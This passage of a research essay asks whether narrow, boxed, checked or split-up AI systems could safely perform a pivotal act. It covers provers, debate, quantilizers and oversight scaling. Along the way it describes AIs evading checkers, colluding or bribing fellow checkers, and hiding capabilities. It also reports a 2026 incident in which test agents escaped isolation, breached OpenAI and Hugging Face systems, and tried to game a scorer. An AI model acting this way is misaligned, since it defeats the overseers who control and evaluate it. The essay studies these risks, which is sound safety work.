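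| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | It might affect the radio waves through the currents in its own chips |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in only a few bits | It can send extra information by choosing when to answer |
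| People control the timing and ask which of two policies is better | It can recommend the one that helps a future hostile AI |
| It supplies only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, and a program reports 1 or 0 | The system might actually work, but it is now useless |

The last safeguard is strong because the AI has almost no choice about what to say, and nobody reads its proofs. It also doesn't know the checking program's exact code, so it would have trouble exploiting a bug. It can still refuse to prove a true theorem, so a 0 doesn't show that the theorem is false, but people can trust a 1 if the checker is sound.

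Alice suggests that the machine could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's work would advance by perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. If the AI could propose theorems too, it would have a rich channel again and might introduce a dangerous idea into the design of later AI systems.

A commenter pointed out that people could get a whole solution one bit at a time. They could ask whether a problem has a solution that starts with 1, then ask about the next digit, and so on. A design a million bits long would take about a million questions. This makes the machine much more useful but brings back some of the danger, because if several designs meet the specification, the AI can steer people towards one of them by declining to prove that the others exist.

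*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, extends the box to every problem whose solution a program can check quickly. It also suggests interactive proofs, in which the checker and the AI exchange messages. Typically, the checker asks random questions that the AI can't predict. If each round exposes a false claim half the time, the claim has less than one chance in a million of passing all 20 rounds of a 20-round check. Interactive proofs can also establish that some problems have no solution, which is closer to showing that a design has no flaw. But someone has to state the problem mathematically first.

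### A plan for the prover

Arbital complains that nobody had a pivotal use for such a machine, but promises that MIRI would make the oracle a research priority if a reader thought of a clever enough one. Yudkowsky told Ngo that such a plan would "immediately trump everything else".

In April 2022, the pseudonymous azsantosk proposed a pivotal act that uses a mathematical AI. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* adapts an earlier plan, which azsantosk had called stupid in the hope that others would improve it. The AI would earn $100 billion or more from uses in finance, materials science and other fields. The money would pay for a private or multinational intelligence agency to watch for dangerous AI research, and the AI would help the agency by breaking codes and finding software flaws. The agency would then persuade researchers to stop and help enforce international bans.

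One commenter saw two plans in the proposal, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. Many clever people already work on the first, and azsantosk agreed that a very rich backer could supply the money without any AI. Breaking codes to uncover secret projects might require the AI, but knowing about a project doesn't stop it. The proposal therefore depends on the bans, and azsantosk admitted to having spent much less time on that part. Governments willing to agree to bans and enforce them could do so without the prover.

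### The mathematics of 2026

In 2022 the prover, like the plan, was hypothetical, but the prover now exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families, and the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

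About 42% of the main results also have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable. He worries about the results without a Lean proof and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

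He had reason to worry. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

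The model's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows that checking can be much easier for a machine than for people. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find its solution to a famous problem about the equations, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. Nearly two months later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* described mathematicians as still trying to follow the argument. OpenAI has also claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematics underlying particle physics, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

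These results make a superhuman prover look much more feasible, but none of the announcements mentions a theorem whose proof would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. So the main objection to the Provability Oracle still applies, and it is arguably stronger because people now have hundreds of new theorems and the danger remains.

OpenAI's model also differs from the machine Alice designed. It writes papers for people to read, and several mathematicians suspect it thinks up some of its own problems, because they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of such specialised questions. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model already has the freedom Bob thought too dangerous.

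### From the formal statement to the world

A Lean proof guarantees less than people often assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic expression, together with a wrong proof, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

which fails at x = 0, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT quietly used the correct one and produced a Lean proof that passed. Anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would have believed a false step.

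Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. At one point the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the code doesn't certify the arguments in the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

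Even if the code matched the paper perfectly, the statement might not express what people wanted. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls this the "faithfulness gap". Lean certifies that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant.

A proof about an engineering design also depends on how accurately its equations describe the world. Suppose an AI designs a brain scanner and proves that it never heats tissue by more than one degree. The proof must start from equations for how tissue absorbs energy. If those equations leave out some property of blood vessels, the scanner could burn the patient even though every step of the proof is correct. Engineers can test the equations, but the results will have the usual uncertainty of experiments. Proving that the scanner does no harm of any kind would require a formal definition of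 harm, which nobody has.

### From software to politics

Most outputs that could end the danger are not proofs. This table ranks several kinds, starting with the easiest to check.

| Output | What people can check beforehand | What they may learn only by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a stated theorem | Every step | Whether the theorem describes the real problem |
| Software | Its behaviour in many tests, and sometimes a proof that it meets a specification | Faults that the tests and the specification leave out |
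| Physical design | Calculations, simulations and prototypes | Rare failures, slow side effects and behaviour at full scale |
| Biological design | Effects on cells and animals in a laboratory | How it spreads, evolves and affects other living things |
| Political plan | Its factual claims and similar cases from history | How people respond, especially those who want it to fail |

The order depends mostly on how easily and safely people can repeat a realistic test. Engineers can run a program a million times overnight, but they could still miss an instruction to behave differently on a certain date. Biologists have to grow things to test them, as researchers did in 2025 to find out which of their designs for whole viruses worked. A government can try a particular treaty offer only once, and its rivals will remember the attempt.

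An uploading machine mainly involves physics and biology, so people could check much of it before scanning anyone. A plan to stop unwilling laboratories worldwide also depends on politics, and its most important part is the hardest to check.

### A checker that misses one flaw in ten

Suppose a checker catches 90% of flawed designs and approves every sound one. If half of all submitted designs are flawed, only about 9% of the approved ones will be, so the checker is quite useful against honest mistakes.

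Now suppose the producer wants a flawed design to get through and tries 50 independent ones. The chance that the checker catches all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so at least one gets through 99.5% of the time. In general, if a flawed design passes with probability *p* and the producer tries *n* of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A much better checker, which misses only 1% of flawed designs, would still approve at least one of the 50 about 39% of the time. To keep that risk to 1%, the checker could miss only about one flawed design in 5,000.

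Stopping at the first rejection could protect people from a producer that can't predict the checker's decisions, because a checker that passes 10% of flawed designs would catch nine on average before it passed one. A producer that can predict those decisions could create 50 designs privately, discard those it expects the checker to catch, and submit one of the others. The operators would see only a design that passed at the first attempt. The 10% rate wouldn't apply to that design, because they measured it on ordinary flawed designs and the producer chose this one because it expected it to pass.

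This selection can happen without any scheming. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents resubmitted unchanged models to try for a higher score by chance.

The figure of 99.5% assumes that the checker's decisions on the 50 designs are independent. A checker that always recognises one kind of flaw will catch every design that has it, but if it never recognises another kind, a producer that discovers this can get a flawed design approved every time. Yudkowsky expects people to have such blind spots, because he thinks human judges make regular and predictable mistakes.

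### Weaker judges and stronger systems

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much a checker loses by being less capable than the producer. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to outwit an overseer: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a simulation called Wargames. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

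They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the untrusted system were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for intermediate overseers, so a trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check the next. Oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in Wargames, and less often with larger gaps.

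The code result is discouraging because software is near the top of the ranking. But these rates come from curves fitted to game results, and an overseer in a game has much less time and equipment than engineers testing a machine. So the games are better evidence that a large gap in ability matters than they are of how often people would approve a dangerous design.

More recent evidence is mixed. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers did well on papers whose writers, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to hide anything. People did badly at spotting false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. Checking seems to work much better on a document with honest mistakes than on text written to convince.

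### Tests, explanations and trusted tools

Supporters of checking can reply that people could test a design in stages as well as read it, increasing the scale only after each stage goes well. This suits uploading, which scientists could try on animals first. Staged tests are less likely to catch a flaw that appears only at full scale or after several years, and they take time that the project may not have.

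Operators could also refuse any output they don't understand. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) makes a related proposal for mathematics, that every proof should have a version someone can check with limited time and resources. Yudkowsky objects that an AI whose actions people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that subject. This seems too strong, because people can often understand an idea they would never have found. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to prove that a ruler and compass can't trisect every angle, but an undergraduate can now follow the proof.

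It is less clear whether an AI would give them such ideas. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. Another mathematician, quoted by Infobae, called some of the manuscripts AI slop. Operators who insisted on clear explanations would have to reject some correct answers, perhaps including the one they needed.

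The third reply is to use tools that people already trust, such as simulators, proof checkers and weaker AI systems. Even an untrusted AI can be a useful critic, because people can check any flaw it points out. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for mismatches in the part of the Navier-Stokes proof that concerned them. In under four minutes, it found the extra derivative and gave the lines of code where it appeared. But if a critic reports no flaws, the design may be sound, or the critic may have missed a flaw or withheld it.

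Yudkowsky takes the last possibility seriously. In point 35 he imagines one misaligned superintelligence checking another's design for nanotechnology. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that let the design through, and the checker could accept without the two exchanging a message. He excludes human-level systems from this version of the argument because they couldn't verify such a commitment. A weaker checker would therefore be less likely to collude, though the designer could also deceive it more easily.

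## Whether a large task can be split into small checkable ones

People who can't check a large design may still be able to check each of a million small steps. If a separate weak system did each step, no system would have to understand the whole project, and none could take over the world by itself. A large enough collection of harmless AIs might therefore carry out a pivotal act together, even if any single AI able to do so would be dangerous.

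Companies already build things that no employee could build alone. The person who designs an airliner's landing gear doesn't need to know how the radar works. But aircraft makers have had a century to learn how to divide the work, and nobody has built any of the machines that a pivotal act might need.

### Services and small questions

The engineer Eric Drexler described one version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing part of an aircraft. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can do almost anything, although no single system has to be generally capable.

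Translation is Drexler's main example. A perfect translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Its builders would gain nothing by giving it long-term plans. Drexler also separates learning from competence. A company's training process does the learning, and the finished product may never change, so engineers can test it at length before anyone uses it.

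Drexler expects many of his AI services to be superintelligent at their jobs, and he relies on limits to their tasks, time and resources rather than to their skill. Passive safety would also require that a service with vast knowledge be unable to use it for anything other than its job.

In Christiano's version, called amplification, a person starts with a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as whether a brain scanner is safe. They split it into smaller questions, give each one to a copy of an AI assistant, and combine the answers. The builders then train a new assistant to give these combined answers directly, and repeat the process with the new assistant. If each question splits into ten, six rounds produce a million small questions, and people should be able to follow the reasoning behind each answer.

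The nonprofit Ought tested this kind of task splitting with people before language models were good enough to do the work. In an early experiment, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it, with notes, to a stranger who did the same. In later experiments, people judged small parts of an argument without seeing the rest. The method worked on some problems, but the experiments didn't establish whether a group working this way could match an expert who sees the whole problem. Ought later turned to building research software with language models.

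### Voting on a million steps

If each step of a long job succeeds 99.9% of the time, 1,000 steps all go right only 37% of the time. Now suppose that three independent workers do every step and the majority decides. A step then fails only if at least two of them make a mistake. If each worker has an error rate of *e*, the chance of this is at most

3e² − 2e³

or about three in a million here. The whole job now succeeds 99.7% of the time.

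This improvement depends on the workers making different mistakes. Suppose that in one error out of ten, all three make the same mistake, perhaps because they are copies of one model that misreads a certain instruction. Voting can't catch these errors, and the success rate falls to about 90%. Adding copies hardly helps, because even a thousand of them would misread the instruction the same way. With 10,000 steps, the job would succeed at most 37% of the time, however many copies voted.

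*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive test of this approach. The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution had usually failed with more than five or six disks. This experiment used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

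The researchers gave each move to separate calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The researchers threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. They kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and the system got every move right.

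If a correct answer comes up with probability *p* and has only one rival, the chance that it is the first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99.9% and a lead *k* of 3, a step fails about once in a billion times, so the whole job fails about once in a thousand attempts. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer job would need only a little more computation per step.

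The model's errors were mostly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, one step took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict.

The experiment shows that a weak model can carry out an enormous plan, but the researchers supplied the plan. A short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose to test whether the model could carry out a plan rather than devise one.

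The voting method also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. That is a reasonable assumption for moving a disk, but it may not hold for making a discovery. If only one attempt in a thousand finds the crucial idea, voting will discard it.

### Following one branch of an argument

Amplification may require answers to a million small questions. Debate is meant to reach the same conclusion by checking only a few of them. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the two methods are closely related.

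*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some software, and a second AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The second objects to one step, which uses a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

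If each claim in an argument rests on ten others, for six levels, a full check has to cover a million claims at the bottom, while a debate follows only one path down. The judge can trust the result if the critic would have found any flaw. An AI that expects the critic to find flaws has little reason to include them.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with human debaters and judges. The researchers fixed several problems. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let opponents question a copy of the debater who couldn't see how the debate had continued. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake in the argument for it.

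For example, a quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody can factor a large enough number in a reasonable time. Whichever range the judge examines, the debater can divide it again.

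Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick. Their physics questions worried them more, because on every one a dishonest debater could build an argument that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell from an honest one. If one step in a thousand-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge has to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must also have a mistake somewhere.

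They concluded that a judge can trust only arguments short enough to check or ones that would still hold if a few steps were wrong. This excludes much of what experts know. A doctor may be right to trust a diagnosis because of experience with thousands of patients, yet be unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can be too long for it to write out in a form people can judge.

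### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true and how these probabilities depend on each other. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates. Apart from a small reward for its opening answer, the prover earns points only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and it earns more for larger errors.

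Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can reject the overall conclusion because exactly one claim is false, while giving each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that it can't find itself.

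An honest prover needs two things to win. It must be able to answer every smaller question its argument depends on, and the argument must be *stable*. Stability means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is no more than

ρε

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the positive ones lost their majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step may be enough to destroy the conclusion.

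If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the method rejects them, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Many machine designs are more like the proof than the drug studies because one bad part can ruin them, but engineers can add backup parts.

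The method has other limits. It rewards correct answers on average, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate, and it assumes that training leads the two systems to play the game well. It doesn't correct human judges' consistent mistakes. The estimator may also need a lot of computing, because the theoretical bound on its size grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a round. The guarantee is a theorem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments with language models to future work. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in its definition of stability. The three newest of the six authors found and fixed the error.

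### Insight and the design of the division

Solving a hard problem often requires connecting two seemingly unrelated facts, which a worker who sees only one of them can't do. Meyerson and colleagues hope to divide even this kind of work. In their preliminary system, some agents proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were simple. The system gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. But people have known how to break up multiplication for centuries, so this is weak evidence that the system could split problems nobody knows how to divide.

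A better reply is that the work of finding an insight doesn't have to be split up if people can easily recognise the insight once it is found. Thousands of systems could each propose a complete idea, and others could test the proposals. Chen and colleagues' agents did roughly this, but it works only where somebody already has a good test.

Someone also has to decide how to split the task. If people can't, they need an AI that can, and an AI that understands a world-changing project well enough to plan every part of it may be dangerous even if the AIs that carry out the parts aren't. Drexler replies that people can keep the strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less for strategy than for tactics and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they follow it. This approach, like a narrow system, suits uploading much better than a struggle against capable rivals.

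### Harmless parts in a dangerous whole

A computer runs any AI by doing enormous numbers of additions and multiplications, each harmless on its own. Meyerson and colleagues mention these operations as a reason to hope that useful divisions also exist at a higher level. But a dangerous system can be made entirely of safe components, so a division is useful only if people can understand what the parts do together.

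Drexler accepts that a collection of services might begin to behave like a single agent, and says the conditions for avoiding this need more study. His main safeguard is to limit each service's task, time and resources, and to control what information passes between services. Meyerson and colleagues similarly argue that people could confine and audit their tiny agents more easily. But a service or agent that sees only one step can't warn anyone that the whole project is harmful.

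The whole task can also go wrong without any plot. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), discussing Drexler's report, relays the worry that AI services will be better at meeting objective targets, such as getting clicks, than at vaguer aims, such as giving readers something valuable. If a project gives each part an easily measured target, every part may meet its target while the project fails at something nobody measured. Testing the assembled result would catch some of these failures, but it would require the large check that splitting the task was meant to avoid.

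### Components that cooperate

Debate assumes that each AI wants to beat the other. Yudkowsky doubts this would hold for very capable systems. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate and leave people out, because they could reason about one another's code and people can't do that reliably. Point 35, in the edition published by MIRI, extends this to schemes that set AIs against each other: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". His example is the nanotechnology checker that accepts a bribe.

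Drexler thinks collusion is fragile because builders can use many different systems in different roles, including some assigned to find fault with the others. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts this argument from the 2019 report. If 20 independent checkers each had a 90% chance of staying silent about a plot, the chance that all 20 would do so is only 12%. But if they were copies of one model, they might all make the same choice. One reader who found Drexler convincing still expected two-player arrangements such as debate to end in collusion as the players became superintelligent.

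Drexler's case is stronger when the components are weak. When he and Yudkowsky discussed collusion online, Yudkowsky said he could believe that fairly weak systems wouldn't cooperate with each other. But he asked, as he usually did, how they would stop stronger systems. Drexler answered that weak systems could excel at bounded work in engineering, planning and mock attacks, and that people could use them to build physical defences before any hostile AI was ready. He compared this to bolting a table to the floor so that nobody could flip it.

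Yudkowsky still preferred his single nanotechnology AI, because AIs that watch each other for deception have to think about minds and deception. Another participant agreed with Drexler that such weak systems would be enough, but thought it would take at least 100 times the resources going into general AI to find them before careless researchers built a more integrated system.

### Which parts of a pivotal act would divide

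The candidate acts contain some work that looks easy to divide and some that doesn't.

| Part of the act | How well it divides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software or inspecting records for a treaty | Well | The items are largely separate, and people can test many of them |
| Running alignment experiments | Well | Each experiment can have its own score |
| Designing scanning tools and fast computers | Partly | Engineers have divided similar designs, but must test the assembled machine |
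| Deciding which details of a brain affect thought | Poorly | It depends on a theory that nobody has |
| Working out what would show that a superintelligence is safe | Poorly | A sound-looking step may rest on a mistaken idea behind the whole argument |
| Stopping rivals who resist | Very poorly | Each move depends on the rivals' response and on the state of the whole plan |

The work that divides well is mostly work that people already know how to do, given enough time and staff. It could still be part of a weak pivotal act, because a million AI workers may supply labour that no government could hire in time. Repairing most of the world's important software might be one such job. Uploading a brain also needs a theory of which details in the brain matter, and a million workers who each follow instructions correctly may never produce one.

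## How much safety is lost as a system becomes strong enough

Supporters of narrow training, output checks and task splitting all hope to get more useful work out of an AI without making it more dangerous. Yudkowsky expects this to fail. The disagreement is easier to see on a scale. Suppose one number could measure how capable any person, group or machine is:

- H is the most that people can do unaided.
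- D is the least capability that is enough for some sufficient act.
- S is the most capability a system can have and still be passively safe.

A weak pivotal act exists only if

H < D ≤ S

If D is no higher than H, people can already end the danger, as supporters of an international halt believe. If D is above S, every system able to perform the act could also cause a catastrophe, which is Yudkowsky's view. A commenter on his debate with Ngo gave the comparison between D and S as a reason to discuss pivotal acts, arguing that people mostly don't have to worry about the danger if AI becomes dangerous only far above the level that a pivotal act requires.

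A small gap between D and S might not help anyone. Suppose D is 60, S is 64, and each generation of models is 10 points more capable than the last. If the generations fall at random points on the scale, the chance that one lands in the gap is 40%. Builders could aim for the gap, but they would have to know both levels to within a few points, and the only direct test of S is to build stronger systems until one causes a catastrophe.

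### Room that one scale hides

Real systems have many abilities, and a single number can hide the difference between a useful system and a dangerous one. Suppose engineering and strategy are each scored out of ten, with strategy covering deception, persuasion and planning against opponents. Suppose also that taking over the world requires at least 6 in both, while inventing a brain scanner requires at least 8 in engineering and 2 in strategy. A system with 9 in engineering and 3 in strategy could invent the scanner but not take over, while a system with 6 in both could take over but not invent the scanner. Both have a total of 12, so they would seem equally dangerous and equally useful to anyone who looked only at the total.

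This room exists only if great engineering skill can't make up for poor strategy. If a total of 12 were enough for a takeover, perhaps because the system could build weapons that nobody knew how to resist, the system with 9 in engineering and 3 in strategy would be dangerous too. Builders also need a way to produce such an uneven system. If their training methods always bring strategy to within two points of engineering, a system with 8 in engineering will have at least 6 in strategy. Work on games and proteins gives encouraging evidence that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but there is little such evidence for anything like a brain scanner.

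The system would then have to stay uneven while people used it, without learning strategy or getting it from other AI systems. Its builders would also have to know that its strategy score was really 3, not a 7 that the system was hiding.

Low-impact AI might leave room in another way, if its penalty for changing the world exempts one large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein defend such exceptions by arguing that people often have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want than of all the bad ones they fear. But one of their proposed penalties applies if knowing whether the AI was ever switched on helps predict the future more than knowing other facts does, and few facts would help more if the AI performed a pivotal act. The method also depends on giving the AI the right goal, so it doesn't raise S.

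### An exact trade-off

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out one version of the trade-off exactly for her quantilizer. The quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, *q*.

With a *q* of one tenth, the quantilizer ignores nine tenths of ordinary behaviour and so takes each remaining action ten times as often as a person would. If every harmful action happens to be in the top tenth, the expected harm is ten times the ordinary amount, and it can't be more than that. In general,

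expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / *q*

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the same limits, at most 10 times the ordinary harm when a quantilizer picks from the top 10% of actions and at most 100 times when it picks from the top 1%. These limits hold however badly the builders specified the goal, because they don't depend on how the quantilizer ranks the actions.

Suppose an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. With a *q* of one in a thousand, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most one in a thousand. But suppose also that only one ordinary action in a million would end the danger from AI. The quantilizer chooses at random from the best thousand of every million actions, so even if it ranks that act first, it will pick it only once in a thousand tries. For the quantilizer to pick it reliably, *q* has to be about one in a million. The limit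 on the chance of catastrophe is then 100%, so it no longer guarantees any safety.

| Fraction *q* | Best possible chance of picking the act | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns match because the example makes the act and the catastrophe equally rare. If the act has frequency *f* and the ordinary chance of catastrophe is *h*, the two columns are *f*/*q* and *h*/*q*. Changing *q* scales both equally, so their ratio stays the same. Sufficient acts would have to be at least 50 times as common in ordinary behaviour as catastrophes to give a 50% chance of the act and at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

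Long projects reduce safety further. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For a very mild system that picks from the better half of ordinary actions, one choice can at most double the expected harm, but twenty in a row can multiply it by about a million if the harm comes from one particular combination of choices.

### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on harm is only as good as the collection of ordinary actions the quantilizer chooses from. If nobody would ever take the act that ends the danger, the quantilizer will never pick it. If the collection comes from a computer model's predictions of what people would do, a *q* of one in a million selects from the strangest of those predictions, where small errors in the model could matter more than anything people actually do.

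Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also assumes the effects people left out of the goal can't be enormously good. Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand does great hidden good and another one in a thousand does equally great hidden harm. These effects cancel on average, so ordinary behaviour looks safe, but a quantilizer with a *q* of one in a thousand might pick only the harmful actions. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. Actions that could end the danger from AI or make it much worse seem to have effects of this kind.

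Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each, a system trained to maximise a flawed score found a way to score well while doing badly at the real task. The hopping robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than these systems on all three tasks, but they clearly beat simple imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory's guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so the experiments are a better test of quantilizers as a practical tool than of the theory.

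The forum post *When to use quantilization* gives two conditions for the assumptions to be realistic. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough, and the people who supply the examples must convey everything important through either the stated goal or their own behaviour. The post says "the jury is still out" on whether any potentially pivotal task meets these conditions. It describes pure imitation as somewhat reassuring, and says this could include brain emulation and splitting human reasoning into small steps, but notes that it would basically produce faster thinking, not better thinking.

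Taylor's result describes one way of choosing actions, so it doesn't prove that every system must trade safety for power at this rate. AlphaFold, for example, doesn't choose actions from a human repertoire, so the quantilizer's limit doesn't apply to it. The limit is also a worst case for builders who don't know which actions are harmful. If they could remove 99% of the catastrophic ones from the collection before the quantilizer chose, *h* would fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million. With a *q* of one in 500,000, there would still be up to a 50% chance of picking the act, but at most a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Choosing at random helps here, because the quantilizer can't search for the flaws that a checker misses. But builders would have to know that their checker catches 99% of catastrophic actions, and they have no collection of catastrophes to test it on.

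### Harmful behaviour in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' computer-security skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended the AI agents to work separately and offline. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

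METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied the agents' records from the week of the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Their work was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about.

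Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any of them could alone, so whether a system is below S depends on how many copies are running and whether they can find each other.

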